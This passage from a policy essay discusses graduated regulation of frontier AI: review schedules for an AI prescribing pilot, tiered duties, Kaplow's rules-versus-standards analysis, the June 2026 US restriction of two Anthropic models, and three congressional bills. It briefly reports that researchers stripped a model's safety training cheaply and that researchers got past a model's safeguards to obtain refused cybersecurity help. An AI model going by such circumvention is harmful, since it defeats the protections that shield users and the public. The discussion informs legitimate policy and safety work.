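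Oversight can also loosen as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400 patients, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

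Under such a schedule, reviewers who find no serious errors in 100 independent cases can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. This may be enough for acne creams, because errors are usually mild and correctable. It would be of little use for a catastrophic risk, because a model that causes a disaster once in every 1,000 uses could still pass 500 reviews without incident.

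A track record also applies only to the version that produced it. If Nolla Health replaced the underlying model after 500 patients, it would make sense to return to an earlier stage of review, unless tests had shown that the new version made no additional errors. Plans approved in advance, as for medical devices, could state which updates keep the record and which restart it.

### Duties that come in degrees

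Reporting is the easiest duty to increase in steps. A developer near the bottom of the scale might send the regulator a single page with the model's compute and main test results. A developer higher up would add full risk assessments and report more often. These documents cost little to produce, and the regulator can see from the lower-tier reports which models are approaching the next threshold.

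Testing requirements can increase in very small steps, because each extra task makes the score more precise. A regulator could ask every covered developer for a 20-task test, then require a larger one only if the first result leaves real doubt. A model far below the threshold needs only the small test, while one close to it may need 280 tasks and a human trial. How much testing a developer must do then depends on how uncertain the classification is, which makes more sense than tying it to a fixed amount of compute.

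A law can also graduate security duties, but not by dropping individual safeguards, because a thief will use whichever entrance the company left unprotected. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels according to the attacker a company should be able to stop, from amateurs at the lowest level to the most determined operations of the most capable states at the highest. Each level is a complete set of protections against that attacker, so a developer can move up as its models become more dangerous.

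Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try a hosted version or give the weights to a few trusted laboratories. But it can't reverse a public release, and others may then be able to remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of compute.

The benefits of open weights are also hard to provide in part. People can run the model privately, study it, adapt it to neglected languages and avoid depending on a few companies. For these reasons Toh and Jain would keep weights open in their lowest tier and sometimes in the middle one, but never in the top tier. The boundary below the top tier is therefore a large notch for an open developer, who couldn't publish a model that crosses it, whereas a hosted model could still be offered with stricter controls on its users.

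Legislators can make the approach to that boundary more gradual, but they can't remove it. They could require the developer to run the model on its own servers for six months before releasing the weights, and to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks itself during that time. This would give everyone more evidence before an irreversible decision. Basing that decision on compute alone would be unwise, because so much depends on one classification and small changes in compute are such weak evidence of danger.

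### Rules against standards

Graduated systems add lines, categories and exceptions, and lose some of the advantages of a single bright line. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, compares rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. Kaplow argues that the essential difference is when officials decide what the law requires. Officials who write a rule decide most of this before anyone acts, while those who write a standard leave it to the judge or regulator who later examines the case.

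A rule costs more to write than a standard because somebody has to study the problem and choose the number in advance. But a standard costs more each time people use it, because companies pay lawyers to predict what an official will decide and the official has to investigate every case. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

Suppose a rule for AI models costs $20 million to develop and $100,000 each time someone applies it. A standard costs $2 million to write and $1.1 million per case. The rule costs $18 million more at the start and saves $1 million per case, so it becomes cheaper after 18 cases. If technical progress forces the agency to replace the rule every two years, the rule is cheaper than the standard only if more than 18 cases arise in each two-year period.

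The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each released two major models a year, regulators would face 20 decisions in two years. At that scale, a rule and a standard would cost nearly the same, and regulators could afford to judge each model individually. But customers and open-source developers fine-tune models many thousands of times a year. No agency can judge each of those versions, so the law needs a rule for deciding which ones deserve attention.

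The comparison also has to include how developers behave before any official acts. A developer can calculate its training compute during planning and learn whether SB 53 will apply. If it had to predict whether an official would find its model "dangerous", it might spend too much on precautions or guess. Kaplow pointed out that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily learn what it requires, and this compliance can make up for the rule fitting individual cases less well.

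Kaplow also objected to the common claim that rules are crude and standards are precise. A rule can consider ten factors just as a standard can, so comparing a one-line rule with a ten-factor standard means comparing a simple law with a complicated one. The American chip controls, which combine limits on performance and density, are a complicated rule.

A fixed number also has a political advantage, because lobbying mostly happens while legislators draft the law. An official who can decide each case will hear from the company, its competitors and whoever holds power. Lobbying was heavy in California, and opponents' concerns helped raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but after the bill became law no company could ask an official to change the threshold for one model.

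The main argument on the other side is that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. This fits Kaplow's analysis fairly well. A duty to publish can keep the same wording for years, while a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard may need constant revision.

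### The American restrictions of June 2026

The United States provided an example of case-by-case control in June 2026. Early that month the White House issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

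Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so within a day it suspended both models for everyone. The government disclosed no specific threat, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, but it acted after Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse.

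On 26 June the government allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use the model without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The episode lasted 18 days.

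Discretion allowed the government to act quickly on a problem that no compute threshold could have detected, since Fable 5's training compute didn't change when somebody got past its safeguards. A written rule might also have been too broad. One that required the withdrawal of every model with a known way around its safeguards would probably have covered most models on the market, so someone had to judge whether this method mattered.

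That judgement is difficult to assess. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic said other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials may have had information they couldn't publish, but without a public finding, nobody outside the government could compare the danger with the harm from withdrawing the models.

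The recall was very disruptive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Foreign governments that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own networks also lost its help. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the recall "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

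Other developers couldn't learn from the decision which test they had to pass, or how strong their safeguards had to be, to avoid the same treatment. Customers also faced uncertainty. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off.

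Discretion also raises doubts about officials' motives. Earlier in the year, the government had imposed sanctions on Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. A court blocked those sanctions with a preliminary injunction. The civil liberties group EFF calls the sanctions unconstitutional retaliation and regards the export controls as part of the same campaign. Even if the officials acted only on the evidence about Fable 5, they had no published criterion to cite in their defence.

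The June decision would probably have done less damage if the government had begun with an intermediate measure, such as restricting only the cybersecurity functions or limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners. It adopted the second option two weeks later, after every customer had lost access.

The government has since made its approach more regular but hasn't adopted a fixed threshold. According to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, the voluntary framework created under the executive order covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A developer whose model is slightly behind the best can't be sure whether this standard covers it. The institute considers the system effectively a form of licensing, because companies saw from the June restrictions what might happen if they didn't volunteer. In early December, a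 White House task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three proposals in Congress would replace these improvised controls. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ a lot in how much they rely on fixed thresholds.

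The FRONTIER Act has the most tiers. In the version introduced in July, each tier adds to the duties of the one below (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report for each model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework; registration; yearly independent audit |
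| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The bill measures the company figures over 36 months and includes affiliates, so a company can't avoid a tier by postponing one purchase past the end of a year, as a bank can by shrinking its trading in December. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue conditions, so a laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing stays in the lowest tier, as it does under SB 53.

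The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them. This is the wrong restriction for compute, since better training methods are a reason to lower that threshold.

In addition to its tiers, FRONTIER would give the Commerce Secretary limited discretion to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could request a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

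A provisional order could have covered the whole June episode, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. The bill also makes this procedure the only way a federal official can restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that preferred export controls could still try to justify them on other grounds, so courts would have to decide how much this clause prevented.

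Critics object that developers make the first decision about releasing a high-risk model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that the July version lets developers weigh the costs and benefits of release, although they have a strong incentive to go ahead. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues still describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

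Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its most important duty would take effect all at once. Suppose the requirement began at a compute threshold, and a review took two months and cost a developer $100 million in lost sales. If extra compute were worth as much as in the earlier example, developers who would otherwise use up to three times the threshold would stop at it. Quick reviews, or letting developers serve vetted customers during the review, would reduce this incentive.

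An approval requirement also depends on the agency's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a proposed evaluation gate run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would work only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are so few laboratories, the institute suggests, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. MONITOR and FRONTIER, however, both rely on independent verifiers.

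The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs stresses that the bill can adapt as the technology changes, and Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it would give companies "clear rules". The rules can be both adaptable and clear if the regulator publishes precise standards and revises them often. If it decides each case under broad wording, developers will know little more than they did in June.

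Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A limit on growth could catch a series of small modifications that each look harmless, because it applies to their combined effect. Regulators would still need a reliable measure of capability and a maximum rate of growth, and a company close to its limit might delay an improvement until the next period.

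The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model trained at the end of that period will need about a fifth as much compute to match one trained at the start. A compute threshold written into the final bill would therefore already be too high when the duties began.
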